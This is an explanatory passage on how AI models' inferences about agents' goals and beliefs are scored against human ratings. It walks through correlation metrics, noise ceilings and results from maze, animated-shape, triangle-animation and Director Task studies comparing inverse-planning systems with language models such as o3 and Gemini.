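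## Scoring agreement with people when several goals remain possible

The food-truck answer keys work because the solver sees the complete route and the student follows a known search rule. Observers often have neither advantage. Halfway through a maze, a player may have taken only steps that lead towards two gems at once. The player wants one of them, but the steps so far don't reveal which, so an observer who understands the evidence will rate both equally likely. Scoring answers against the player's actual goal, which the designer of a simulation knows, would instead reward an observer who made a lucky guess and named that gem with certainty.

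One alternative is to ask for graded judgments, or ratings of how likely each goal is. People seem comfortable giving them. In their benchmarking paper, Ying and colleagues asked participants for a rating and their confidence in it. Many ratings fell between the extremes, although the tests' answer keys allowed only those. People often reported high confidence in these intermediate ratings, which makes sense because someone can be quite sure that two goals are about equally likely.

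### From ratings to a correlation

The LIRAS study makes the most detailed comparison of this kind. Participants watched a player move through a maze and rated how likely each of four gems was to be the player's goal, from 0 (extremely unlikely) to 100 (extremely likely). The researchers then normalised each person's ratings to add up to one. Ratings of 90, 90, 10 and 10 and ratings of 45, 45, 5 and 5 both become 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05, so normalising keeps the ratios between the ratings but discards their overall level.

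The next step is to average people's ratings and calculate the correlation with the model's:

r = Σ(h − h̄)(m − m̄) / √[Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²]

Here h is the average human rating of a gem, m is the model's rating, and h̄ and m̄ are their averages over all the gems. The result runs from −1 to 1. The table compares three invented models with people who cannot decide between gems A and B.

| | A | B | C | D | Correlation with people | Average difference |
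|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | – | – |
| Certain of B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Slightly cautious | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Almost undecided | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.19 |

For the model that gives B a probability of 1, the top of the fraction is 0.2 and the bottom is 0.4 × 0.866, or 0.346, so the correlation is 0.58. Scoring only the most likely gem would give this model full marks, because B is one of people's two top choices, whereas correlation lowers its score for ruling out A.

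The model in the last row barely distinguishes the gems, but its ratings still correlate perfectly with people's because correlation ignores how widely the ratings are spread. The last column shows the average difference between the model's ratings and people's, which reveals this problem and is worth reporting alongside the correlation.

Researchers usually pool the ratings from many scenes into one correlation, which can hide failures on the ambiguous ones. Suppose that 12 of 16 mazes have an obvious answer, which people rate 0.85, and a model matches their ratings exactly. On the other four, people are split as in the table, but the model gives 0.85 to one of the two gems they rate highest and 0.05 to every other gem. The model's correlation with people is only 0.58 on each of these four mazes, but 0.91 when all 16 are pooled. Researchers who care about uncertainty should therefore report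 the ambiguous scenes separately.

### How high could a correlation go?

Even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1 with ratings from a sample of people, because average ratings vary slightly from sample to sample. Researchers often estimate this limit with split-half reliability. They divide the participants into two random halves, average the ratings in each half, and correlate the two sets of averages. The result depends on the split, so they repeat this many times. In the animated-shapes study, for instance, Ying and colleagues averaged the results across 1,000 random splits.

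It is tempting to read split-half reliability as the highest correlation a model can reach, but the real limit is higher. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, discuss the same problem in brain recordings, where it is a known source of misleading scores. Half of a sample gives a noisier average than the whole sample, and the split-half calculation compares two of these noisier averages. A model's ratings are compared with the average of everyone, and they need not contain any sampling noise of their own. Two steps correct for this:

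- Reliability of the full sample = 2r / (1 + r), where r is the split-half correlation. This is the Spearman–Brown correction.
- Highest expected correlation = √(reliability of the full sample).

With a split-half correlation of 0.78, the reliability of the full sample is 1.56 / 1.78, or 0.88. The square root of that, 0.94, is the highest correlation a model could be expected to reach, so a model at 0.78 would still have plenty of room to improve.

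A model can even agree with half of a sample better than the other half does. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) gives an example in which a language model predicted how survey answers differ by ideology. Two halves of the respondents correlated with each other at 0.35, while the model's predictions correlated with a half at 0.47.

The corrected figure is also an estimate. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) notes that a model may occasionally exceed it by chance because the data are finite. The paper also uses a lower benchmark, the correlation between one person's ratings and the average of everyone else's. A model that reaches this benchmark agrees with the group as well as a typical individual does.

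The model's own answers may also vary from run to run. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), which concerns ratings of how authentic images look, accounts for this by setting the limit at the square root of the product of human and model reliability. If human reliability were 0.88 and model reliability 0.80, the limit would be 0.84, compared with 0.94 when only human reliability is counted.

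### The scenes in the LIRAS study

The LIRAS researchers used three kinds of scene. Two come from earlier experiments, for which only the average human ratings were available:

- **Food trucks (78 scenes).** These are Baker and colleagues' scenes of a student looking for lunch. The observer rates the student's desires and beliefs.
- **Astronaut (47 scenes).** An astronaut crosses coloured terrain to a space station and may pick up care packages on the way. The observer judges how costly each terrain is to cross and how rewarding each package is.

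The third kind is a maze with doors, keys and gems, for which the researchers collected new ratings. A player wants one of several coloured gems and may need keys to reach it. The basic version has 32 mazes, and one key opens one door of the same colour. Three variants, with 16 mazes each, change this rule in the written instructions so that a door takes two keys, a key opens every door of its colour, or a key opens a door of a different colour. Another 30 mazes have two players, one of whom helps the other get a gem.

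Each maze in the three variants also appears in the basic version with the same pictures. Any difference in people's ratings between the two must come from the instructions or from chance differences between the different groups of people who rated them.

### How LIRAS produces a rating

LIRAS divides the work between a planning program and Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small Google language model that accepts images.

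1. Gemini translates the written rules into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. The translation lists the kinds of object and what each action requires and changes. With ordinary keys, for example, opening a door would use up the key, while with reusable keys the player would keep it.
2. Gemini writes a description of the agent. This includes its possible goals, what it can see and, where relevant, what it might believe and how much each action might cost it.
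3. Gemini looks at each frame one grid cell at a time and records what the cell contains. The program then works out which action leads from one frame to the next.
4. An inverse-planning engine lists every combination of goal, belief, reward and cost. For each one, it calculates how probable the agent's steps would be, using the same kind of softened efficiency rule as Baker and colleagues. It then adds up the results to get a rating for each gem, belief or terrain.

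If the code fails to run, Gemini generates it again. All the scenes use the same general prompt with one toy example, so nobody has to build a new model by hand for each kind of task.

The researchers compared LIRAS with three models that reasoned step by step and then answered directly: Gemini 2.0 Flash on its own, GPT-4o, and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. They also tested an ablated version of LIRAS that kept the first three steps but replaced the engine with Gemini, which read the formal descriptions and wrote the ratings.

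### The results

The first table gives the correlations with people's average judgments on the older scenes.

| System | Food trucks, beliefs | Food trucks, desires | Astronaut, rewards | Astronaut, terrain costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4o | −0.03 | 0.15 | −0.20 | −0.17 |
| o3 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| LIRAS without the engine | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.20 | −0.08 |
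| LIRAS | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The second covers the mazes. The last row is not from the paper. It applies the two-step correction to the split-half figures above it.

| System | One key, one door | Two keys per door | Reusable keys | Different colours | Two players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
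| o3 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| LIRAS without the engine | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.45 | −0.11 | 0.53 |
| LIRAS | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| People, split-half | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Highest expected correlation | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The researchers describe LIRAS's maze results as roughly at the noise ceiling of the human data, which assumes that split-half reliability is the ceiling. After the correction, LIRAS is 0.14 to 0.20 below the ceiling on every set. Even if the published figures already include the Spearman–Brown step, the ceiling would be between 0.85 and 0.89.

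There is no split-half figure for the older scenes, since it requires individual ratings. A useful comparison is Baker and colleagues' hand-built model, which scored 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs on a slightly smaller set of the food-truck scenes. LIRAS therefore did about as well as a specialised model on beliefs but left a good deal unexplained on desires.

The results for o3 vary more than the paper's summary suggests. The researchers report that o3's correlation averages 0.63 on the classic scenes, but this is the average of all nine columns in the two tables. On the four classic columns alone, o3 averages about 0.53 and LIRAS 0.79. On the mazes, the averages are much closer, at 0.72 for o3 and 0.76 for LIRAS. One of o3's maze scores may be a copying error, because the correlation and confidence interval are identical for the basic mazes and those with two keys per door, although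 one set is twice as large as the other.

On the astronaut scenes, o3 was slightly ahead of LIRAS for terrain costs but far behind for rewards, possibly because the route shows terrain costs more directly. If the astronaut walks around a purple patch, purple is probably hard to cross. But to judge how much a care package is worth, the observer has to weigh its value against the extra effort of fetching it. The study did not test this explanation.

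o3's weakest maze result was a correlation of 0.52, in mazes with reusable keys. This is well below what a perfect model could achieve, but it may be about as good as a typical person's. If 20 people rated each maze and their differences from the average were random, a split-half correlation of 0.80 implies that one person's ratings would correlate at about 0.50 with the average of the other 19. o3 has a slight advantage in this comparison because its ratings are averages of three runs.

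### The same maze under two rules

The LIRAS researchers show one maze in detail. The player walks a few steps up and then turns right. Gem B is on the right, and no locked door blocks the way to it. The player needs blue keys to get gem A. One blue key is nearby on the left, and another is far off in the top right corner.

When each key opened one door, people and LIRAS favoured gem B. A player who wanted A, C or D would have gone left to the nearer key, so turning right is evidence against those goals.

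When keys were reusable, people and LIRAS rated A and B almost equally likely. The player made the same moves as when keys could not be reused, but the key in the top right corner could now open both blue doors on the way to A, so a player who wanted A also had a good reason to turn right.

o3 changed its answer in the opposite direction. It rated A and B about equally likely when each key opened one door, and favoured B when keys were reusable, with ratings of 10, 60, 5 and 25 for A to D. GPT-4o gave 5, 80, 5 and 10. If people's average ratings were the 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05 of the earlier example, o3's answer would correlate with them at 0.46 and GPT-4o's at 0.55. GPT-4o would come out ahead although it was more certain of B, because o3 gave a quarter of its total to D.

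o3's explanation described fetching the far key, returning and unlocking two blue doors to reach A. It had apparently understood the new rule, but it rated A lower because that plan was longer and needed a key. LIRAS doesn't lower a goal's rating just because the plan is long. It treats all the gems as equally likely at the start and lowers a gem's rating only when the player takes steps that would be an inefficient way to reach it. o3's answer would make more sense if players tend to choose gems that are easy to get. That is a reasonable assumption about someone who can pick any gem, but people's ratings suggest that they didn't make it here.

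This explanation is weak evidence of how o3 reached its answer. The researchers could not see its actual reasoning, so they asked it to justify its ratings. They found factual mistakes and illogical statements in these justifications even when the ratings resembled people's.

A single maze could also be unrepresentative. Because the pictures are identical under both rules, the researchers could subtract each gem's rating under one rule from its rating under the other, then correlate the model's differences with people's. This would test the effect of the rule more directly than a separate correlation for each set of mazes.

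### Does a model need a separate inference engine?

The ablation is the study's best evidence for explicit inference, in which a separate program, the engine, calculates how well each hypothesis explains the steps. Removing the engine from LIRAS lowered the correlation from 0.80 to 0.03 for beliefs about the food trucks, and from 0.87 to 0.20 for the astronaut's rewards. Both versions had the same descriptions of the scene, so misreading the pictures can't account for this difference. However, the descriptions themselves seem to have helped on the mazes. With two players, Gemini scored 0.11 from the pictures and 0.53 when it also had the formal descriptions, still without the engine.

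Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, found a similar benefit with a different system, which uses a language model to propose possible goals and beliefs and estimate how probable each action is, then combines the estimates with Bayes' rule. If the answer is still too uncertain, the system adds more mental states or earlier steps to its calculation. With GPT-4o making the estimates, the system answered 75.5% of Jin and colleagues' household questions correctly, compared with 44.0% when GPT-4o answered directly from the same extracted information. On Shi and colleagues' two-person test, the figures were 81.4% and 63.6%.

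But these experiments show only that particular models needed help, not that every model does. Without an engine, o3 nearly matched LIRAS on most of the mazes. The LIRAS ablation removed the engine only from a system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much weaker model than o3. The ablation also required Gemini to read formal planning code, which may be a poor format for a language model. In the maze study by Ying, Tan and colleagues, GPT-4o did worse with a formal description than with a picture. The missing test would give o3 the symbolic descriptions, preferably with a plain-language version as well, and measure how much the engine still adds.

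The choice of scenes also favours inverse planning. LIRAS uses the two older domains partly because hand-built models of this kind already fit people's judgments there. The scenes are grids that Gemini can read cell by cell, and the instructions list every action and rule, as the engine requires. People can often infer unstated rules, such as that a student cannot walk through a building, but LIRAS needs them stated.

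o3's scores suggest a narrower conclusion, that it had particular trouble inferring beliefs and desires when the agent could see only part of the scene. Zhang, Jin and colleagues found the same pattern without pictures. They gave o3-mini-high, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, text captions of the food-truck scenes. Its correlation with people was 0.52 for desires and only 0.03 for beliefs. On a goal-inference task in which everything was visible, it reached 0.97, slightly above the 0.93 of their own system. An engine may therefore have added little on visible goals even in 2025, while hidden information remained difficult.

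o3 is now several generations old, and nobody seems to have published results for newer models on the LIRAS scenes. The closest evidence on inference comes from *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), which compares 46 people with language models in text games. The score is the shortfall in success compared with always choosing the most probable answer. People fell short by 0.058 on average and GPT-5 by 0.019. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a shortfall of 0.228 when it answered without extended reasoning but only 0.022 with it. These games don't involve an agent's goals, but they show that a language model can do much of this kind of calculation in its own reasoning, without a separate engine.

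*Theory of Mind in Action* (2025) is closer to the mazes in content. A helper in a grid of keys and doors gets requests such as "Can you help me unlock the blue door there?" when there are two blue doors, and has to use the other player's movements to decide which one the player means. Helpers built on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, came close to human participants, although people more consistently chose efficient ways to help.

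Explicit inference can also be part of training. *MindZero* (2026) trained a model to infer which two coloured blocks a person on a grid wants to put together. During training, a planner estimated how likely the person's actions would be under different goals. A model trained this way could then answer without the planner.

Even the highest correlation with people's ratings doesn't by itself show how a design reaches its own. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, found that GPT-4o approximated human judgments on a simple task but failed a logically equivalent one. Its predictions of people's actions also often conflicted with its inferences about their minds. A designer could check for the same conflict in the mazes by asking the model how likely the player's next step would be if the player wanted A, and how likely if the player wanted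 B. If the model rates the step as equally likely either way, seeing that step should not change its relative ratings of A and B.

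## Animated shapes: intention from motion alone

An observer can guess that someone opening a fridge is probably looking for food without following the person's route. Tests with filmed people or furnished rooms contain many such cues, including faces, speech and the usual purpose of objects. A model may have learned from its training data which cues go with which intentions. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, raise this objection to several existing tests, including Jin and colleagues' household videos. One remedy is to replace people with plain shapes. A triangle has no expression or voice, and a coloured square gives no hint of why anyone would go there, so an observer can infer an intention only from the movement.

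The agents in the grid tasks also have no faces, but they move one square at a time, and a designer can list their steps. Animated shapes can push, block and drag one another, so the speed and smoothness of their motion may matter as much as where they go.

Two recent studies use such shapes differently. In one, the solver knows the shapes have goals and picks from a list. In the other, the solver just describes what happens, and the score depends partly on whether the description mentions goals or thoughts.

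### Two agents, four corners and 36 goals

For the first study, Ying and colleagues made 500 animations, called PHASE. Each shows two trapezoids, the agents, on a flat surface with walls, circles and a coloured square in each corner. A physics engine calculates what happens when an agent hits a wall or grabs a circle. Each agent sees only part of the scene. The agents also differ in size and strength, so one that leaves a circle behind may not want it, or may be too weak to move it.

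There are 36 possible goals, such as getting the blue circle to the red square, keeping the green agent away from the yellow square, or reaching the other agent. The two agents' goals combine into four kinds of interaction:

| Scenario | How the goals relate | Relation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative | Both agents share a goal | Friendly | They carry a circle to the yellow square together |
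| Independent | The goals differ but don't conflict | Neutral | They go to different squares |
| Competing | The goals conflict over one object | Adversarial | They pull a circle towards different squares |
| Opposing | One agent tries to prevent the other's goal | Adversarial | One chases while the other flees |

Ying and colleagues checked whether the programmed agents behave plausibly. They gave three people goals and had them control the agents from a keyboard, and asked other participants how likely people were to act as the agents did. The average rating was 4.06 out of 5 for videos of agents controlled by people and 3.98 for videos of programmed agents.

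On the 100 test videos, people judged relations more accurately than goals (0.89 versus 0.78). They also agreed closely with one another (split-half correlations were 0.92 for goals and 0.96 for relations).

### Simulate, compare, revise

Ying and colleagues propose a model called SIMPLE to explain how people do this. It adds physics to inverse planning. Each hypothesis in SIMPLE specifies both agents' goals, whether either wants to help or hinder the other, and how strong each one is. The model tests hypotheses in a cycle:

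1. It makes 15 initial guesses from rough cues, such as which square an agent is getting closer to.
2. It simulates each guess. A planner chooses the agents' actions, and a physics engine calculates the resulting motion.
3. It compares the simulated positions with the observed ones.
4. It picks a short stretch of the video, favouring stretches where the simulation went wrong, and uses that stretch to propose a revised hypothesis. A revision that fits the whole video better will usually replace the old hypothesis.
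5. After six rounds, it adds up the probabilities of all the hypotheses that share a goal.

The fit between a hypothesis and the video is:

P(observed motion | hypothesis) = exp(−β × total distance between simulated and observed positions)

Here β is 0.05. Suppose the simulated motion differs from the observed motion by a total of 10 units when the red agent wants the yellow square, and by 40 units when it wants the blue square. If both hypotheses were equally likely initially, yellow is now exp(0.05 × 30), or about 4.5, times as probable as blue.

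Looking at one stretch at a time helps because a mismatch often has a local cause. For instance, a simulation might follow the red agent correctly until the agent grabs a circle, then go wrong because the real agent drags the circle more slowly. The guess about the agent's goal may be right and only the guess about its strength wrong.

SIMPLE's probabilities correlated with the spread of people's answers at 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relations. Three alternatives had correlations below 0.6: Gemini 2.5 Pro; SocialGNN, a neural network that Ying and colleagues trained on PHASE; and a version of inverse planning without physics, which records only facts such as whether an agent is touching a circle. The version without physics did well at recognising that independent agents have a neutral relation, but it got only 35% of their goals right.

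These comparisons give SIMPLE some advantage. Its simulator is essentially the program that made the animations, so it starts with an accurate account of how the agents plan and move. It also uses a small network, trained on PHASE videos, to estimate the agents' strength. Even so, it leaves much of people's judgment unexplained. A perfect model could reach about 0.98 for goals, based on the correction for split-half reliability. Ying and colleagues also doubt that people run this many simulations when they recognise an interaction at a glance.

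The sample answer in Gemini's prompt may have lowered its correlation, regardless of how well it understood the videos. The sample gave two of the ten required goals probabilities of only 0.12 and 0.11. A model that copied this pattern, giving the right goal 0.12 and dividing the rest evenly among the other nine, would have perfect accuracy, but its correlation with viewers who all chose the right goal would be only 0.35.

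Accuracy is therefore a fairer measure of Gemini's understanding. Ying and colleagues chart Gemini's accuracy without giving exact values, and describe it as low in competing scenarios.

The results also don't show that a model has to simulate physics to judge such scenes well. *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025) instead tunes video models on people's judgments.

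### Why a tug-of-war looks like teamwork

Whether two agents carry a circle together or pull it in opposite directions with unequal force, both hold it and all three shapes move in the same direction. If one agent pulls left with a force of 5 and the other right with a force of 3, the circle moves left as if pulled by a single force of 2, and the weaker agent is dragged along. A viewer can't see the forces and has to infer them from how slowly or jerkily the circle moves.

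SocialGNN got none of the relations in competing scenarios right, often mistaking competing agents for collaborating ones. SIMPLE got 91% of them right because two agents with a shared destination would not move so irregularly in its simulations.

SIMPLE was less accurate on the competing agents' goals, scoring 0.59 compared with 0.76 for people. In one video, the agents are trying to take the blue circle to different squares, and the green agent eventually steals it from the red one. SIMPLE identified the red agent's goal but inferred that the green agent mainly wanted to keep the circle away from the yellow square. The mistake is understandable because taking the circle to one corner usually means taking it away from another, so both goals fit much of the same motion. The evidence that separates them may come only at the end. The test also included few competing videos, so SIMPLE's accuracy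 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.41 to 0.77.

Ying and colleagues suggest that a lack of physical common sense partly explains Gemini's trouble with these scenes. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that Gemini processed only some of the frames and missed the jerks that distinguish a struggle from teamwork.

### Triangles that persuade and mock

Zhang and colleagues tested nine more recent models with the Frith-Happé animations, which psychologists have used for more than two decades. Each silent clip lasts about 20 seconds and shows a large and a small triangle. The study used twelve clips, four of each type:

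- **Mental-state clips:** one triangle persuades, mocks or deceives the other.
- **Goal-directed clips:** one triangle chases or follows the other.
- **Random clips:** the triangles drift about independently.

Zhang and colleagues gave the models each clip as 16 evenly spaced frames, numbered in order and arranged in a four-by-four grid, rather than as video. They asked each model to describe what happens in the animation, without mentioning thoughts, feelings or the type of clip in the prompt.

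Three smaller language models then scored each description on two scales from the original human studies. Intentionality runs from 0 to 5 and measures how much the description attributes mental states to the triangles. *A psychometric investigation of the multiple-choice version of Animated Triangles Task* gives "they just move around" as an example of a 0 and "the big triangle tries to persuade the small triangle" as a 5. Appropriateness runs from 0 to 3 and measures how well the description fits the story the animators intended. The scoring models received the type of clip and its story, as the human raters in the original studies did, but not the name of the model that wrote the description.

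For comparison, Zhang and colleagues used average human scores that Fulvia Castelli and colleagues published in 2002. The table gives the averages for the mental-state clips and how far each is from the two human groups' averages.

| | Intentionality | Appropriateness | Distance to non-autistic adults | Distance to autistic adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-autistic adults | 4.3 | 1.7 | 0 | 1.84 |
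| Autistic adults | 2.9 | 0.5 | 1.84 | 0 |
| Average of nine models | 2.31 | 0.94 | 2.13 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.08 | 1.42 | 1.25 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.00 | 1.33 | 1.35 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 2.92 | 0.92 | 1.59 | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.67 | 0.92 | 1.81 | 0.48 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 3.64 | 1.93 |

The distance treats the two scores as coordinates and measures the straight line between them. For the average of the nine models, the calculation is:

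- To non-autistic adults: √[(2.31 − 4.3)² + (0.94 − 1.7)²] = √(3.96 + 0.58) = 2.13
- To autistic adults: √[(2.31 − 2.9)² + (0.94 − 0.5)²] = √(0.35 + 0.19) = 0.73

All nine models were closer to the average for autistic adults than to the average for non-autistic adults on these clips. On the goal-directed and random clips, the models' average was closer to that of non-autistic adults.

Which group an individual model is closer to depends partly on how the two scales are combined. One point is a third of the appropriateness scale but a fifth of the intentionality scale, so the unadjusted distance gives more weight to intentionality. Dividing each difference by the length of its scale still leaves the average of the nine models closer to autistic adults (0.19) than to non-autistic adults (0.47). But it puts Gemini 3.5 Flash closer to non-autistic adults (0.26) than to autistic adults (0.31),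 and GPT-5.5 about equally far from both groups. Every model scored below non-autistic adults on both scales, and this finding doesn't depend on how the scales are combined.

### What the group comparison can't show

On average, the models used less mental-state language than autistic adults, but their descriptions fit the intended stories better. So although the models' average is close to that of autistic adults, the models don't necessarily respond as autistic adults do. Comparing averages also doesn't show how much the people within each group differed.

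Even among people, a low score on these clips can depend on who made the animation as well as on the viewer's ability to infer intentions. *A cross-cultural examination of bi-directional mentalising in autistic and non-autistic adults* describes an experiment by Edey and colleagues in which autistic and non-autistic adults made their own triangle animations. Each group had trouble interpreting the other's clips. Earlier studies used clips made by non-autistic experimenters, so part of the difference they found between autistic and non-autistic viewers may reflect a mismatch between animator and viewer. *Kinematics and observer-animator kinematic similarity predict mental state attribution* also links people's answers to how closely their own movements resemble the animator's.

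A language model has no movements of its own, so this explanation can't apply to it in the same way. The comparison only describes scores and doesn't justify diagnosing a model or drawing conclusions about autistic people. Zhang and colleagues also say they use the groups only as reference points.

### Did the models use the motion?

Sixteen frames from a 20-second clip are more than a second apart. A triangle's quick nudge or hesitation can happen between frames, and a model has to work out the movement by comparing positions across the grid. The low scores could therefore reflect trouble reconstructing the motion rather than interpreting it.

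Zhang and colleagues tested part of this explanation by removing the numbers from the frames. With the numbers, five of the nine models gave their highest intentionality scores to mental-state clips, lower scores to goal-directed clips and their lowest to random clips, but none did so without the numbers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these five models had trouble recovering the order of the frames.

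The change from zero to five is weaker evidence for this than it appears. The ranking uses median scores from four clips of each type, so a shift of half a point can create or break a tie. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, scored 3 on mental-state clips both with and without numbers. Its scores moved into the expected order because those for the other two types fell. Across all nine models, the average intentionality score for mental-state clips rose only from 2.25 without numbers to 2.31 with them.

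Two further tests, on four of the models, are more revealing:

| Input for mental-state clips | Intentionality | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| 16 frames in order | 2.65 | 1.08 |
| 16 frames in reverse order | 2.56 | 1.06 |
| One frame from the middle | 1.96 | 0.73 |

Given a single frame, which contains no motion, the models still got about three quarters of their usual intentionality score. Two triangles near an enclosure may be enough to prompt a story, especially if a model was trained on descriptions of such experiments. On random clips, the score rose from 0.98 to 1.48 when the models saw only one frame, so the additional frames seem to have helped them recognise that nothing intentional was happening.

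Reversing the frames made almost no difference, even to the appropriateness score. A reversed clip can still look intentional, since a chase played backwards is still a chase with the roles exchanged, but the intended story should fit it less well. The small drop suggests that the models relied little on the direction of events. The evidence would be stronger if people had described the reversed clips too, because nobody knows how far their scores would drop. Zhang and colleagues also ran these two tests only once per clip, compared with three times in the main study.

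They chose the grid after comparing it with real video on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not one of the nine models. The scores for descriptions based on the grid were 85.8% similar to the scores for those based on video, and the grid used about an eighth as much input. This is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison covered only three clips, one of each type. With a sharper version of the same grid, the similarity was only 48.2%, which is hard to explain unless the measure is very noisy. Even a perfect match would show only that Gemini did no better with video; the stills could still lose things that a person would see in it.

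### Asked only to describe

Since the prompt doesn't ask about minds, a low intentionality score could mean that a model didn't recognise the persuasion, or that it did but described the shapes literally anyway. People readily use mental terms without being asked, as Heider and Simmel's viewers did. But what counts as a good description may be different for a person watching a film than for a model given a grid of numbered stills.

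A model could get the good results on random clips without understanding anything about the motion. If it described every clip as shapes moving around, its descriptions of the random clips would score low on intentionality and high on appropriateness, which is the right pattern.

A follow-up question such as "What does the large triangle want?" would help, as would the multiple-choice version of the test, in which people sort each clip into one of the three types and then choose what each triangle feels in the mental-state clips. If a model answered these questions correctly after giving a literal description, its low score would reflect how it describes the clips. But the questions suggest that the triangles may have minds, so they don't test whether a model would think of this by itself.

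The scoring adds more uncertainty. The judges reproduced the published scores of 14 sample descriptions from the original studies to within half a point, but those samples appeared in papers from 2000 and 2002, so they may have been in the judges' training data. No human raters scored the descriptions that the nine models wrote. Zhang and colleagues corrected an earlier version of the judges' instructions that included the score to expect from a typical person, which had raised the models' average intentionality score to 2.46. Leaving out judges from the same family as the model being scored did not change the median scores.

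People don't always see the intended story, either. The Transmitter's *People's perceptions of social animations don't always square with researchers' labels* reports on 1,049 adults who watched ten of these animations. They agreed almost unanimously about some but were divided over whether others were social. One of the disputed animations showed a fish-like oval and a circle with a line like a fishing rod. A model that misses the intended story in an ambiguous clip may therefore be answering as many people would. Because there are only four mental-state clips, two extra points on one ambiguous clip would raise a model's average by half a point.

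### Knowing what someone can see, and using it

Zhang and colleagues also gave the nine models the Director Task, a test of perspective-taking. A picture shows a small, a medium and a large block on a table. A figure called the director stands on the far side, and a partition hides the large block from the director but not from the model. The director asks for the largest block to be moved to the right. The correct choice is the medium block, the largest one the director can see.

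The models answered questions about twelve such scenes without first writing out their reasoning. The table shows how many scenes each model got right when asked which blocks the director could see, when asked which block to move, and when asked the second question immediately after answering the first. The last column repeats the intentionality score from the triangles.

| Model | What can the director see? | Which block to move? | Which to move, after the visibility question? | Triangles, intentionality |
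|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 12 | 12 | 12 | 2.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 1 | 2 | 2.67 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10 | 0 | 12 | 3.08 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2.17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 3.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 1.25 |
| Grok 4.3 | 7 | 0 | 6 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 6 | 0 | 8 | 2.92 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1.83 |

On average, the models answered 71% of the visibility questions correctly but chose the right block only 12% of the time. In 78% of cases they chose the block the director couldn't see. When Zhang and colleagues removed the partition, or moved the director to the model's side of the table, all seven models they retested chose correctly at least 11 times out of 12. Those models could therefore see the blocks and understand words like "largest". Several could also take the director's view into account, but did so only after a question drew attention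 to it.

People also show a gap between these two abilities. Zhang and colleagues report a gap of about 44 percentage points for non-autistic adults, 34 for autistic adults, and 59 to 72 for young people aged 7 to 17. The models' average gap was 59 points.

Zhang and colleagues then compared each model with the two adult groups on both tests. Eight of the nine models were closest to non-autistic adults on the Director Task and to autistic adults on the triangles. The researchers conclude that the models don't consistently resemble either group.

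The labels for the Director Task are misleading, though. Claude Opus 4.7 is labelled closest to non-autistic adults, although its gap of 83 points is nearly twice theirs. Kimi K2.6's gap is almost identical to theirs, but only because it got so few of the visibility questions right. Gemini 3.0 Pro answered everything correctly, so its gap is zero, and the rule places it closest to autistic adults. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this last label is an artefact.

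The scores themselves support the contrast better. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest intentionality score on the triangles but never chose the right block when the director simply asked for it. Across all nine models, the correlation between the rankings on the two tests was only −0.19. Nine models are too few to rule out a real relationship, but a good score on one test doesn't guarantee a good score on the other.

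The earlier *Vision Language Models See What You Want but not What You See* (2024) also tested both intention understanding and perspective-taking, and the models of the time did better on intentions. It asked about intentions explicitly, using cartoon animations and ambiguous everyday situations. Newer models' low scores on the triangles therefore don't necessarily mean that models have become worse, because describing a clip unprompted is a different task from answering a question about an intention.

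## Telling failures of seeing from failures of inference

A model can name the wrong goal because it misread the picture or because it reasoned badly from it, and the answer alone often isn't enough to tell which. In the sample food-truck item, the student sees all four trucks and takes M, so the correct answer is M > {X, Y, Z}, with N's rank undetermined. Suppose a model answers M > {X, Y, Z, N}. It may have missed that the student saw Y diagonally from (2,4). If the student had seen only Z, X and M, the route would be Intermediate and the model's answer would be correct. Or the model may have registered that the student saw all four trucks but not allowed for the student looking for N.

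Three procedures help to separate these explanations:

- Ask a control question, which is a simpler question about the same picture. Here it could be which trucks the student had seen by the time it took M. If the model leaves out Y, it either misread the map or forgot that the student can see diagonally, and asking where Y stands would help to tell which.
- Give the model a correct description of the scene in words or symbols and ask about the goal again. If it now answers correctly, the picture was probably the problem.
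- Collect many wrong answers and sort them by the kind of mistake. One answer may be a slip, but a pattern can reveal what the model usually gets wrong.

### Starting with the background colour

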